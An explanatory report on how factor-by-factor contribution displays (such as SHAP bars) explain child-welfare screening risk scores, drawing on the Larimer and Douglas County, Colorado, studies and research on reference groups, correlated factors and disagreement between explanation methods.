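# Factor-by-factor explanations of risk predictions for caseworkers and other users without machine-learning training

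## The screening decision and the risk score

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected abuse and neglect and decide which ones to investigate. Some agencies give the caseworkers who make this decision a risk score, a number that a statistical model computes from government records about the family. The score comes without reasons, so researchers have proposed adding a contribution display, a table or bar graph that lists factors, such as the child's age, and shows how far each one raised or lowered that child's score. Its readers are experts in child protection, but most have no training in machine learning.

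Agencies call a report a referral. They either screen it in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means recording it without investigating. Agencies nationwide received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Federal policy favors wider use of risk scores in screening. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), lists hotline screening first among the uses of predictive models. ACF has since awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to pilot such models, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026).

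### One referral, from the hotline to the team

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with screeners in Larimer County, Colorado. Screeners are the caseworkers and supervisors who decide whether to investigate a referral. The work used a real referral, with the names changed, in which a teacher called the hotline about Abby, a five-year-old who had come to school with a bruise on her arm. Abby often had bruises. She told the teacher that she fell off her bike, and when the teacher raised it with Abby's mother, the mother became aggressive.

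A supervisor sees the referral first and can screen it in at once if a child seems to be in immediate danger. Most referrals wait for a team meeting on the next working day. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), which reports a trial of the risk score in Larimer County, describes three or four teams of about five people meeting each weekday morning. One member looks up records while another summarizes the allegation, the family's history with the agency, and any contact with the criminal justice system in a shared document. The team then discusses the referral until everyone agrees. About 30 percent of referrals lead to an investigation, well below the national share.

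Zytek and colleagues watched the county's screeners for two days in December 2019, before the score came into use. The screeners spent five to ten minutes on a case and reached a decision after one or two minutes of discussion. The team spent much of this time sorting what they knew into risk factors, which are associated with a higher likelihood of abuse, and protective factors, which are associated with a lower one, and then weighing the two lists against each other. Risk factors include a very young child or an adult with a criminal record. Protective factors include a trusted adult in the child's life or a mother who takes steps to keep an aggressive partner away from her children.

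Meetings in Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, ran somewhat longer. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) timed the discussion of 207 referrals there and found an average of 12 minutes, ranging from 1 to 40. The family's history took about three minutes, the new report four and a half, and deliberation a little under three. Any explanation an agency adds to the score has to fit into the time for discussion.

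### What a wrong decision costs

If a team wrongly screens Abby out, the abuse continues, and in the worst cases a child dies. If it wrongly screens her in, an investigator visits a family that has done nothing wrong. Zytek and colleagues write that this can cause long-term distress for parents and children and damage the parents' finances, careers and social standing. The visit also takes an investigator's time, and agencies cannot visit everyone.

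Both errors appear to be common. In 2018, investigators nationwide found abuse or neglect in only 16.8 percent of the cases that agencies had screened in. Using California records from 2014 to 2019, Grimon and Mills calculate that most children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had an earlier referral that nobody investigated.

The Colorado model grew out of a comparison like this. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, computed scores for referrals that Douglas County had already decided. The county had screened in 46 percent of the children with the lowest score, and only 0.3 percent of those children went into foster care or another placement within two years. It had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with the highest score, and 27 percent of those came back in a new referral and went into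 placement within two years. The second result is more troubling. Because of how the model works, a low score is little indication of whether the new allegation is serious, so the county was probably right to screen in some of the low-scoring children.

### The Colorado model

The model is a LASSO regression that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years of the referral. LASSO predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of factors and penalizes the total size of the weights, so weak factors get a weight of exactly zero. Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 501 candidate factors from state child welfare and public benefits records and dropped 41 that related to race, which left 460.

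| Group of factors | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 218 | Sanctions against an adult in a benefits program |
| Child welfare history | 155 | Screened-out referrals in the past 12 months |
| Demographics | 51 | Age of the child |
| People on the current referral | 26 | Number of alleged victims |
| Active cases | 10 | Open court cases |

Many of these factors are the same fact recorded separately for the child, other children, parents, other adults and the alleged perpetrator. Zytek and colleagues count 461 factors in the Larimer County version, which its developers trained on records from across the state.

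In Douglas County, a more complex method, XGBoost, predicted removals somewhat better than LASSO, but the developers chose LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret. Workers benefited little from its being easier to interpret. The full list of inputs is public, but Grimon and Mills report that the designers and the county agreed not to disclose which factors LASSO had kept.

The model outputs a probability, which the software converts into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5 percent of the referrals that the developers used to set the cut-offs, from the lowest-risk 5 percent at 1 to the highest-risk 5 percent at 20. The score is therefore a rank, but it is easy to misread as a percentage. In Larimer County, the chance of removal is below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at a score of 15, and 48 percent at a score of 20. A child who scores 15 ranks above roughly 70 percent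 of referrals but will most likely stay at home. When a referral names several children, each child gets a score, and the highest is used as the referral's score.

The model does not use the current allegation, and the text of a new referral never reaches the servers that compute the score. The 26 factors from the current referral only count the people involved and record their roles, so Abby's bruise, the story about the bike and her mother's reaction do not affect her score. If her family had no history with the agency, the score would probably be low, however alarming the teacher's account was. Grimon and Mills describe how trainers prepared workers for such cases. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history. A child with a long history may get a high score when the current allegation does not meet the legal definition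 of abuse, and the team should then screen the referral out. When a team disagrees with the score, neither the team nor the model has necessarily made a mistake.

Screeners care about harm, but the model predicts removal, which is a decision by the authorities and only a proxy for harm. Vaithianathan and colleagues checked this proxy against records of severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. About 27 percent of these incidents involved children who had scored 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale, in a referral more than 60 days earlier. The score therefore carries information about harm, though most of the incidents fell outside the top scores. The link also looked weaker for Black children. A score above 16 was associated with 3.9 times the risk of a later fatal or near-fatal incident among all children and 1.4 times among Black children, but the numbers were small and the confidence intervals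 overlapped.

In both counties the team hears the allegation before anyone looks up the score, and Douglas County teams also reach a preliminary decision first. The screen shows the score and the matching rate of removal, but not the factors that produced them. Neither county ties the decision to the score. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes a closer link in Pennsylvania, where software preselects a screen-in for scores of 18 to 20 if the household includes a child under 16, and a screen-out for scores of 1 to 12 if every child is at least 7. Supervisors regularly override these defaults.

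### Four ways to explain a score

Zytek and colleagues designed several kinds of explanation for Larimer County's screeners in a prototype tool called Sibyl. Four of these kinds recur throughout the research on explaining predictions.

A contribution is how much one factor raises or lowers one prediction relative to a reference value, such as the prediction for an average referred child. In one Sibyl example, the child is an infant, which raises the score. The child also has two past referrals, which lowers the score because the average referred child has more. A contribution display shows these amounts, calculated from the model and the case, as bars.

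Global importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on a factor across all cases. It can be computed by shuffling the factor's values among the cases and measuring how much worse the predictions become. In the Larimer County model, according to its developers, most of the predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. That is useful background, but it is the same for every child, so a team learns nothing specific about Abby from it.

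A "what if" explanation recomputes the score after someone changes a factor. For example, a screener could ask what Abby's score would be if her records contained no earlier referrals. Because the model learned correlations, a change that lowers the score might not make the child safer if the same thing changed in the family's life.

The last kind uses similar past cases. Software finds children whose factors had nearly the same values and shows what happened to them on a timeline of referrals, investigations and removals. For Abby, these might be other five-year-olds with the same number of earlier referrals, only some of whom later went into foster care.

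### Expertise in the work and expertise in machine learning

Zytek and colleagues distinguish domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the work, from technical expertise in data science or machine learning. Screeners have a great deal of domain expertise but usually little or no technical expertise, so it is misleading to call the readers of these explanations "non-experts," as people often do.

In Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts, one caseworker could say only that a high score meant "there's a lot of risk factors," and others admitted that they had not read the training materials. But the same teams knew which kinds of reporter tend to be reliable, how custody arrangements affect where a child sleeps, and what help a family could get without an investigation. Caseworkers can know all of this without knowing what a regression is, and a data scientist would be unlikely to know it.

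The distinction affects how far an experiment's results apply to screeners. Many studies of explanations recruit lay participants, who have no experience of the decision they are making. These participants may read a bar graph much as screeners do, but they lack the knowledge of the work needed to notice that a factor is irrelevant or that the model lacks something important. A data scientist who tries out a screening tool may read the graph easily but have no idea how to interpret the case.

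### Appropriate reliance

If screeners can know things that the model does not include, an agency should want them to rely on the score appropriately, not follow it every time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, in which people agree with the AI when its recommendation is correct and disagree when it is incorrect.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classifies reliance on AI advice by whether a person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. Suppose a team leans towards screening Abby out, but she is being abused and a high score suggests screening her in. The team relies on the score correctly if it changes its mind, and too little if it doesn't. If the team was instead right to lean towards screening her out and the high score is misleading, changing its mind would be over-reliance.

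Neither the rate at which people agree with the AI nor their overall accuracy can distinguish these situations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received written explanations along with AI advice. When the advice was correct, explanations raised the share of participants who followed it from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, 40.0 percent overrode it without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results imply that explanations increase the number of correct decisions as long as the AI is right more than about a third of the time. But explanations did not make participants better at telling good advice from bad, and the paper warns against concluding that they did.

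Decisions in child protection are harder to check than those in such experiments, where the researchers know the right answer. If a team screens Abby out and nobody ever calls again, the agency does not find out whether it decided correctly. The score is also not quite advice, because it stands for a probability. A 15 means a 14 percent chance of removal, and nothing that later happens to one child can show that 14 percent was wrong. Researchers can get around this by using artificial cases with known answers, which lose some realism, or by following large numbers of real children through later records, which takes years and requires a county willing to randomize.

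### Helpful, understood, or better decisions

Suppose Larimer County adds a contribution display and wants to know whether it works. Researchers could ask the screeners whether they found it helpful. They could test whether the screeners understood it, for example by asking which factor raised a score most, or which way the score would move if a factor changed. Or they could compare the decisions of teams with and without the display. A good result on one of these measures does not establish a good result on the others.

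A screener can find a display helpful, or understand it, without making a better decision. She may find it helpful because it agrees with what she already thought, and then make the same decision with more confidence. Another screener may understand every bar and be no better placed to decide about Abby, because no bar can represent the bruise. Decisions can also improve without an explanation. Grimon and Mills found fewer hospital admissions for injury among children whose teams could see the score, though those teams were not told why it was high or low.

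People's reports about their own reliance are also only a rough guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed them. The correlation between self-reported reliance and how often participants used the AI's explanations was weaker, at 0.26.

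Zytek and colleagues asked screeners about helpfulness, trust and confidence. They could not assess the quality of the screeners' decisions because the factor values in their formal study were synthetic and had no real outcomes attached. They left the effect on decisions to future work.

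## How the length of each bar is calculated

In Sibyl, Zytek and colleagues computed the bars with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides a prediction among the factors, much as a group might divide money it earned together. For most models this takes a lot of computing and some debatable choices, but for a weighted sum of factors, such as the Colorado model, it takes only one subtraction and one multiplication per factor.

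### Dividing a prediction among factors

The rule for sharing comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed it for players who earn a payoff together and want to divide it fairly. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, describe players who join the group one at a time, each demanding the amount by which the payoff rises on their arrival. That amount can depend on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could arrive. Player *j* receives

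$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*S* is a set of players who arrived before *j*, and the sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. *v*(*S*) is the payoff the players in *S* can earn on their own, so the square bracket is what *j* adds to them. *M* is the total number of players and |*S*| is the number in *S*. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders in which three players can arrive. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in *S* arrive before *j*. With three players, it is a third when *S* is empty, a sixth when *S* contains one particular other player, and a third when *S* contains both.

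SHAP treats the factors as the players and the prediction as the payoff, so *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the factors in *S* are known. This is the average prediction, which serves as the reference value, when no factors are known, and the prediction for this child when all of them are. The contributions therefore add up to the difference between these two predictions. The Shapley value also gives equal shares to factors that always add the same amount, and nothing to a factor that never adds anything. It is the only division that has all these properties and also follows a rule for combining games. Lundberg and Lee extended a version of this uniqueness result to explanations. Their result holds only after someone chooses a definition of "knowing only some of the factors", and more than one definition is reasonable.

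Each additional factor doubles the number of sets. The 461 factors in Larimer County's version of the model form more than 10<sup>138</sup> sets. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten factors, so for complex models, software samples some of the sets and estimates the rest.

### A worked example

None of this is necessary for a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a coefficient and adds up the results. Learning one factor then changes the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else one already knows, so the average over all orders is simply that amount. If the factors are independent, meaning that one carries no information about another, Aas and colleagues show that the contribution is

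$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where β<sub>j</sub> is the factor's coefficient, x<sub>j</sub> its value for this child, and x̄<sub>j</sub> its average value in the reference group.

This example uses an invented model with three factors that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Models that turn a weighted sum into a probability usually add in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at 50 percent and negative below that. The reference value is −3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 4.7 percent. The child is an infant with two past referrals and one past placement in foster care.

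| Factor | Coefficient | This child | Average referred child | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one year old | 1.0 | 1 (yes) | 0.1 | +0.90 |
| Past referrals | 0.15 | 2 | 4 | −0.30 |
| Past placement | 1.2 | 1 (yes) | 0.1 | +1.08 |

If a yes-or-no factor has an average of 0.1, one in ten referred children has it. The contributions add up to +1.68 and raise the total from −3.0 to −1.32, which corresponds to a probability of about 21 percent.

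The middle row is the most likely to mislead. Sibyl labels bars that lower the score as "protective" factors, to match the screeners' own vocabulary, so this child's display would list two past referrals as protective. But the model's coefficient is positive, so every additional referral raises the predicted risk. The bar points down only because the average referred child has four. A child with four would have no bar, and a child with five would have a small bar pointing up. To a screener, a protective factor is something like a grandmother who looks in every day, but here it means only that the child has fewer past referrals than average.

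The subtraction also produces bars for factors that are absent. An older child would get −0.10 for not being an infant, and a child with no past placement would get −0.12 for that. In a model with hundreds of factors, most children would have many small bars like these.

### Log-odds, percentages and ranks

The bars in the table add up in log-odds, which few people find intuitive. In percentage points, a factor's effect depends on what else is in the child's record. The past placement adds 8 points to the reference probability of 4.7 percent, bringing it to 12.8 percent. For an infant who is otherwise average, the same placement adds nearly 16 points, raising the probability from 10.9 to 26.5 percent.

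Calculating bars in percentage points therefore requires the full formula. Suppose we compare the child with a single fictional child who has the average value on every factor. The placement adds 8.0 points if it is entered first, 15.6 if entered after age, 6.2 after the referrals, and 12.8 after both. Weighted by a third, a sixth, a sixth and a third, these figures add up to a contribution of 10.6 points for the placement. The same calculation gives 8.9 points for age and −3.1 for the referrals. Apart from rounding, the three bars add up to the rise from 4.7 to 21 percent.

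The reference percentage is the average log-odds converted into a percentage. Because the conversion is not linear, this figure generally differs from the share of referred children whom the authorities remove.

Neither set of bars adds up in points of the 1-to-20 score. The score is a rank, so the number of points a bar is worth depends on how many other referrals have similar log-odds. Where many do, a bar of +0.90 could move a child up several points, but it would add none for a child who already scores 20. Showing "plus three points" next to a factor would require running the full formula on the score itself, because rescaling the log-odds bars would give the wrong numbers.

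### Compared with whom?

Whoever builds the display chooses the reference group. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that a contribution of this kind is an average of many comparisons, one with each member of the group. Choosing a different group changes the bars even though the child and the model stay the same.

Suppose the display compares the invented child with other referred infants. Those infants have one past referral on average, and one in twenty has a past placement.

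| | Compared with all referred children | Compared with referred infants |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value | −3.00 (4.7%) | −2.61 (6.8%) |
| Under one year old | +0.90 | 0 |
| Past referrals | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Past placement | +1.08 | +1.14 |
| Total | −1.32 (21%) | −1.32 (21%) |

The age bar has disappeared because everyone in the new group is an infant. The two past referrals have changed from a protective factor to a risk factor, but both columns are correct.

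*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, drawing on social science research, that people normally explain things to each other by contrast, so it is not in itself a defect that the bars are comparisons. But the reader has to know what the contrast is, and it should be one she cares about. Merrick and Taly give the example of a student whose essay gets a B+ from grading software. The student presumably wants to know what separates the essay from those that got an A−, so a comparison with the whole class would be less useful.

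They found a similar effect in a model of loan defaults. The model gave one high-income applicant a 28 percent risk of default, high enough for a rejection. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 10 percentage points, while income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, the last three factors contributed 2, 2 and 3 points. An applicant who saw only the first set of bars would have concluded that income and credit history had nothing to do with the rejection. A screening team might likewise learn more from comparing a referral with those it usually screens out than with the average referral.

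An average can also hide large differences that cancel out. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had a tiny average contribution to one prediction, although it was the largest factor in over 60 percent of the individual comparisons. The hour raised the prediction in some comparisons and lowered it in others. In the same way, the invented child with exactly four past referrals has no bar for them, even though the model scores her differently from a child with none and from a child with ten.

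### Factors that overlap

The independence assumption does not hold in child protection records, where a child who has been in foster care will usually have had referrals too. To calculate *v*(*S*), software has to fill in values for the factors outside *S*. The "interventional" method draws them from the whole reference group, regardless of the child's values for the factors in *S*. The "observational" method draws them only from cases that match the child on the factors in *S*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of these techniques, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two methods agree only when the factors are independent.

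Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a moving company whose software recommends every man and no women. Applicants' records also state whether they are good at lifting, but the software doesn't use this information. Nine in ten applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the interventional method credits 0.10 to being male and nothing to lifting. The observational method credits 0.05 to each, because knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to know that he is a man. A reader of those bars would think the software gave lifting ability as much weight as sex.

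Experts disagree about which method is better. Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring dependence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they judge explanations against the observational definition, so their warning matters only to someone who accepts that definition. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the question. They trained a logistic regression on loan records, then reset each applicant's factors to the average, starting with those that had the largest contributions. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ordered the factors by interventional contributions, because the observational ones were sometimes large for factors that the model barely used. In a second test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and the observational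 contributions identified more of the 40.

Chen and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. A screener who asks where a score came from is asking about the model, so she needs the interventional bars. Chen and colleagues also show that the simple linear formula holds for these bars even when factors are correlated. The observational method might be more useful to an auditor checking whether the remaining factors stand in for one that the developers left out, such as race.

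Even with the interventional method, the bar lengths depend on how the model divides weight between overlapping factors. Suppose that in the invented data every child with a past placement also has a past court case, and vice versa. Every child then gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 1.2 for the placement and zero for the court case, zero for the placement and 1.2 for the court case, or 0.6 for each. But the display would show a long bar for the placement, a long bar for the court case, or two medium bars, respectively. LASSO tends to keep one of a group of correlated factors and set the coefficients of the others to zero. The Colorado model has many near-duplicate factors, so many of these choices could be arbitrary.

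Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a general version of this point in *The Attribution Impossibility*, with computer-checked proofs. Ideally, a ranking of factors by global importance would match the model, stay the same if the developers retrain the model, and put every pair of factors in order. No ranking can do all three when factors are strongly correlated. If two equally good models rank a pair of factors in opposite orders, a fixed ranking of that pair must be wrong about one of the models. In the symmetrical case, each order is equally likely. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent.

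The theorem is about rankings across all cases, but in a linear model the problem also affects single cases, because a factor with a coefficient of zero never gets a bar. Each child's bars stay the same as long as the county keeps the same fitted model. But if the county retrains the model on newer records, a team might see "court case" where it used to see "placement," with no change in how well the model predicts. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importances from at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties between interchangeable factors. The averages are more stable, but they no longer describe the one model that produced the score.

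The length of a bar also depends on how developers record the factor. The Larimer County model records the child's age both as a number and as a set of yes-or-no factors for age bands. Zytek and colleagues found that people were confused when a band had a large contribution and the number had none, so they merged such factors for display. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much explanations change when developers turn a number into bands. The change was 3 to 14 times larger for SHAP than for LIME, an alternative that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's predictions for made-up cases similar to the real one. Some of that gap may arise because SHAP contributions must, by definition, add up to the prediction, so any change in the prediction must change at least one bar. But LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's when the researchers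 repeated the same calculation.

### Causes and "what if" questions

A long bar for a past placement reflects a pattern the model learned, that children with a past placement are more often removed later. It does not show that the placement put the child in danger. The bar would be the same whether the placement did harm, was a sign of an old problem in the family, or the authorities simply watch such families more closely. Sarpong and Commey call confusing contributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. The mistake is natural for screeners, whose job is to think about what would make a child safer.

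The bars do not necessarily show how the model's output would change if a factor changed. The invented child's two past referrals have a bar of −0.30, but if her record contained no referrals, her log-odds would fall by a further 0.30 and her predicted risk would drop from 21 to 16.5 percent. The bar is negative because it compares her with the average child, who has more referrals, and not because her referrals hold the score down. Asking what would happen if she had fewer referrals instead compares her with a different version of herself. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) draws the same distinction and proposes a separate method for dividing up the change between two specified cases.

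If a model is flexible enough, as even moderately sized neural networks are, a factor's contribution may not show whether increasing that factor would raise or lower the prediction. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a user who sees only the contribution cannot count on doing better than random guessing. The theorem covers every method whose contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, and which treats each factor separately when the model does. SHAP is one such method.

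The proof constructs pairs of models. Near the case being explained, one model's prediction rises as the factor increases and the other's falls. But the factor's contribution also depends on how each model behaves far from that case, where the reference cases lie. The proof adjusts the two models there until the factor has the same contribution in both, so someone who sees only the contribution cannot tell the models apart.

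A worst case like this might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables of the kind that agencies keep. They then used contributions to predict which way the output would move and whether it was sensitive to a factor. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. On the tables, simpler methods that measure the model's slope near the case sometimes did much better. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models in which a single factor determines the prediction but its exact SHAP value is zero. Those models are artificial, so they show only that such a failure is possible.

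Bilodeau and colleagues name linear models, which include LASSO, as an exception. In a linear model, a factor's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Someone who knows that difference can divide by it to recover the coefficient, which answers the "what if" question exactly. But a screener who sees a blue bar labeled "past referrals: 2" would have to know that the average is four and then do the division. From the bar alone, she would get the direction of the effect wrong.

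Changing the input and running the model again is a much easier way to find out what the model would do with a different input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this in general, although a thorough check of a complex model with many factors can take thousands of runs. A single run is enough to answer one question about one child, but the answer is still only about the model.

### When methods disagree

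SHAP is one of several methods for calculating contributions, and the others often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

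Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME. One of their datasets described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven factors each, and is fairly similar to child protection records. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger in a credit dataset with twenty factors, so it may be stronger still for a model with hundreds. The methods disagreed about as much or less for logistic regression as for neural networks, so using a simple model helps somewhat but does not eliminate the disagreement.

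The invented child shows why the disagreement persists. One of the six methods reports the slope, which in a linear model is the coefficient, so her past referrals get +0.15. Another multiplies the slope by her two referrals and gets +0.30. SHAP multiplies the slope by the difference between her two referrals and the average of four, and gets −0.30. All three describe the same simple model correctly, but they measure different changes in the score. The first is for one more referral, the second for two referrals compared with none, and the third for two compared with four. Sarpong and Commey conclude that it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, and that anyone who reports contributions should state the assumptions behind them.

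People seem to choose between methods by habit. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to graduate students, researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses about resolving such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know what to do. Participants chose the study's version of SHAP in about two thirds of the conflicts in which it appeared. If specialists cannot resolve these disagreements, a screening team with ten minutes per case should not be expected to. The agency has to choose a method and a reference group in advance, and explain in training what both mean.

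### The case for additive models

Much of this trouble comes from explaining a complicated model with a simple list. One response is to use a model that is already a simple list. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A generalized additive model makes its prediction by adding a constant and one effect for each factor. Each effect can be a curve, so risk might fall steeply over the first two years of life and then level off. A linear model like LASSO is the special case where every curve is a straight line. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes why such models are easy to explain. If each curve averages zero over the data, the constant is the average prediction on the model's scale, and the height of each curve at the child's value is that factor's contribution.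 These contributions are exact and can be calculated without sampling or a simpler stand-in for the model, so anyone with the curves can check a bar by hand.

This is a strong argument for agencies whose models are already linear, since their bars can show exactly what the model does. In Colorado, outsiders could not check such bars without the list of selected factors, which is undisclosed. Exactness also does not solve several of the earlier problems. Someone still has to choose the reference group, training can still shift weight between overlapping factors, and an exact contribution is no more causal than an approximate one.

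The usual objection to additive models is that they are less accurate because they cannot represent interactions. If a past placement matters much more for infants than for teenagers, an additive model averages the two effects. Developers can add a term for the pair of factors, but that term belongs to both, so the prediction no longer splits into one bar per factor. *Interpretability-by-Design* proposes a compromise in which a factor can have several curves, such as one for infants and another for older children, and simple conditions on other factors determine which curve applies. In tests on 24 datasets, these models never did worse than ordinary additive ones, and on more than half they matched or beat a leading method that uses pairs.

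The compromise keeps one exact contribution per factor but makes "what if" questions harder again. When a child passes her first birthday, the bar for her past placement can also jump, because a different curve now applies to it. In one study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from plots of these models than from the heatmaps that pairwise terms require. But they were reading plots of a whole model, which is a different task from reading one child's bars in a ten-minute meeting.

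## What screeners ask to have explained

A bar can be exact and still be irrelevant to the team's questions. To find out what screeners wanted to know, Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 caseworkers and supervisors in Larimer County. The researchers watched screeners decide without the score, gave them the score alone, asked what else they would like to see, and collected comments on drafts of five displays. Zytek's doctoral thesis, *Systems for Usable Machine Learning* (2025), reports that nine attended the two-day field observation. All 19 joined the session with the score and the interviews that followed.

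### Real cases with only the score

The researchers had reviewed 55 papers on machine learning and explanation and listed seven problems that people have when they use predictions to make decisions. They wanted to know which of the seven the county's screeners would run into.

In a video session, the 19 screeners formed three teams of the usual size, and each team worked through seven to nine of the county's past referrals. For each case, the screeners had the written description of the alleged abuse, the ages of the people involved and a score from 1 to 20, with no reasons given. They discussed each case for the usual five to ten minutes and decided. Afterwards the researchers asked how they had used each score, whether it matched their expectations and whether it had affected the decision. Zytek adds that nobody filtered the cases, so screeners may have seen some of them before. Anyone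 who remembered how a case had turned out would have had less reason to consult the score.

All three teams had reservations, which Zytek and colleagues sort into four problems. The first is distrust. Teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own view. One team, asked whether a score had made it reconsider, answered, "No, [we were] surprised it is that low."

The model has no information about the current allegation, so a team that has just read an alarming one has good reason to stick to its decision when the score is low. Sticking to a decision may therefore not be a sign of distrust, or a problem. The study does not report how the teams' decisions compared with what later happened to the children, so we cannot tell whether the teams were using sound judgment or being stubborn.

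Screeners also had no settled way to handle a score they disagreed with. Sometimes they disregarded it, and sometimes they tried to justify it by guessing how the model worked. One team said that a high score made it "think a little deeper about why the score is so high" and take another look at the family's history. A county would arguably want a surprising score to prompt this kind of review, but the team had to guess which part of the history to look at.

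One team also said it did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately, and added, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." These are separate complaints, and an agency could fix one without fixing the other. The first is about what a score of 15 means for any child. It means a 14 percent chance of removal, which can be shown on the screen next to the score. The second is about why a particular child scored 15, which a contribution display is meant to explain.

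The last problem is an ethical worry that the score might replace thinking. One team said that the model "could be dangerous for people just looking at the number." Social-service staff raised a similar concern in *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a study of a prototype that turns case notes into assessments. Some senior staff feared that junior colleagues would rely on the tool and lose their critical thinking skills. Several participants said that inexperienced workers might adopt a poor output without noticing its flaws.

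The published evidence for three of the four problems in the Larimer County study consists of quotations from a single team. These quotations show that experienced screeners can react this way, but not how common each reaction is.

Zytek and colleagues also ruled out three problems from their original list. Accountability was not an issue because people, not the model, answer for the decision. Screeners already knew the consequences of their decisions from training and experience. And the model could not be predicting something unhelpful, because its developers had built it to provide relevant information. This last argument is weak because the developers' intentions do not determine what screeners find relevant, and Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the model, is one of the study's four authors. Screeners in a Pennsylvania county that also uses a model to predict removal within two years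 had a lot to say about whether that prediction is useful.

### Five draft displays

After the session, the researchers asked all 19 screeners whether more information would be useful and what kind, and suggested options such as the relative importance of factors, answers to "what if" questions and comparisons with past cases. The screeners were confident that they would want to know why the model made its prediction, and thought it would help to know how much each factor mattered. They also wanted to know what steps the model takes, and were interested in what could change about a child to reduce the risk. No display of this model can show which changes would reduce the risk, because the model learned correlations, not causes.

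The researchers then drew detailed mock-ups of five displays and showed them to the screeners.

| Display | What it showed | Where screeners saw a use |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | The factors in this case, each with a bar for how far it raised or lowered the score | During the decision |
| Sandbox | The new score after a user changes up to four factors, and the score after flipping each yes-or-no factor in turn | Supervision |
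| Similar cases | What happened to past children with similar factor values | None during the decision; county officials suggested later review |
| Global importance | A ranking of factors across all cases, with a short description of the model and its performance | Training |
| Factor distributions | For any chosen score, the spread of factor values among past cases and the share of children whom the authorities removed | Training, and finding gaps in services |

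Screeners were most interested in the contribution display. The researchers had expected it to help with all four problems, and it also suited the way teams already worked. Screeners said they normally list risk factors and protective factors side by side, so the researchers added a view that splits the bars into those two lists. They made the contribution display the first thing a user sees. When screeners then reviewed simulated cases, they called it helpful in more than nine out of ten reviews.

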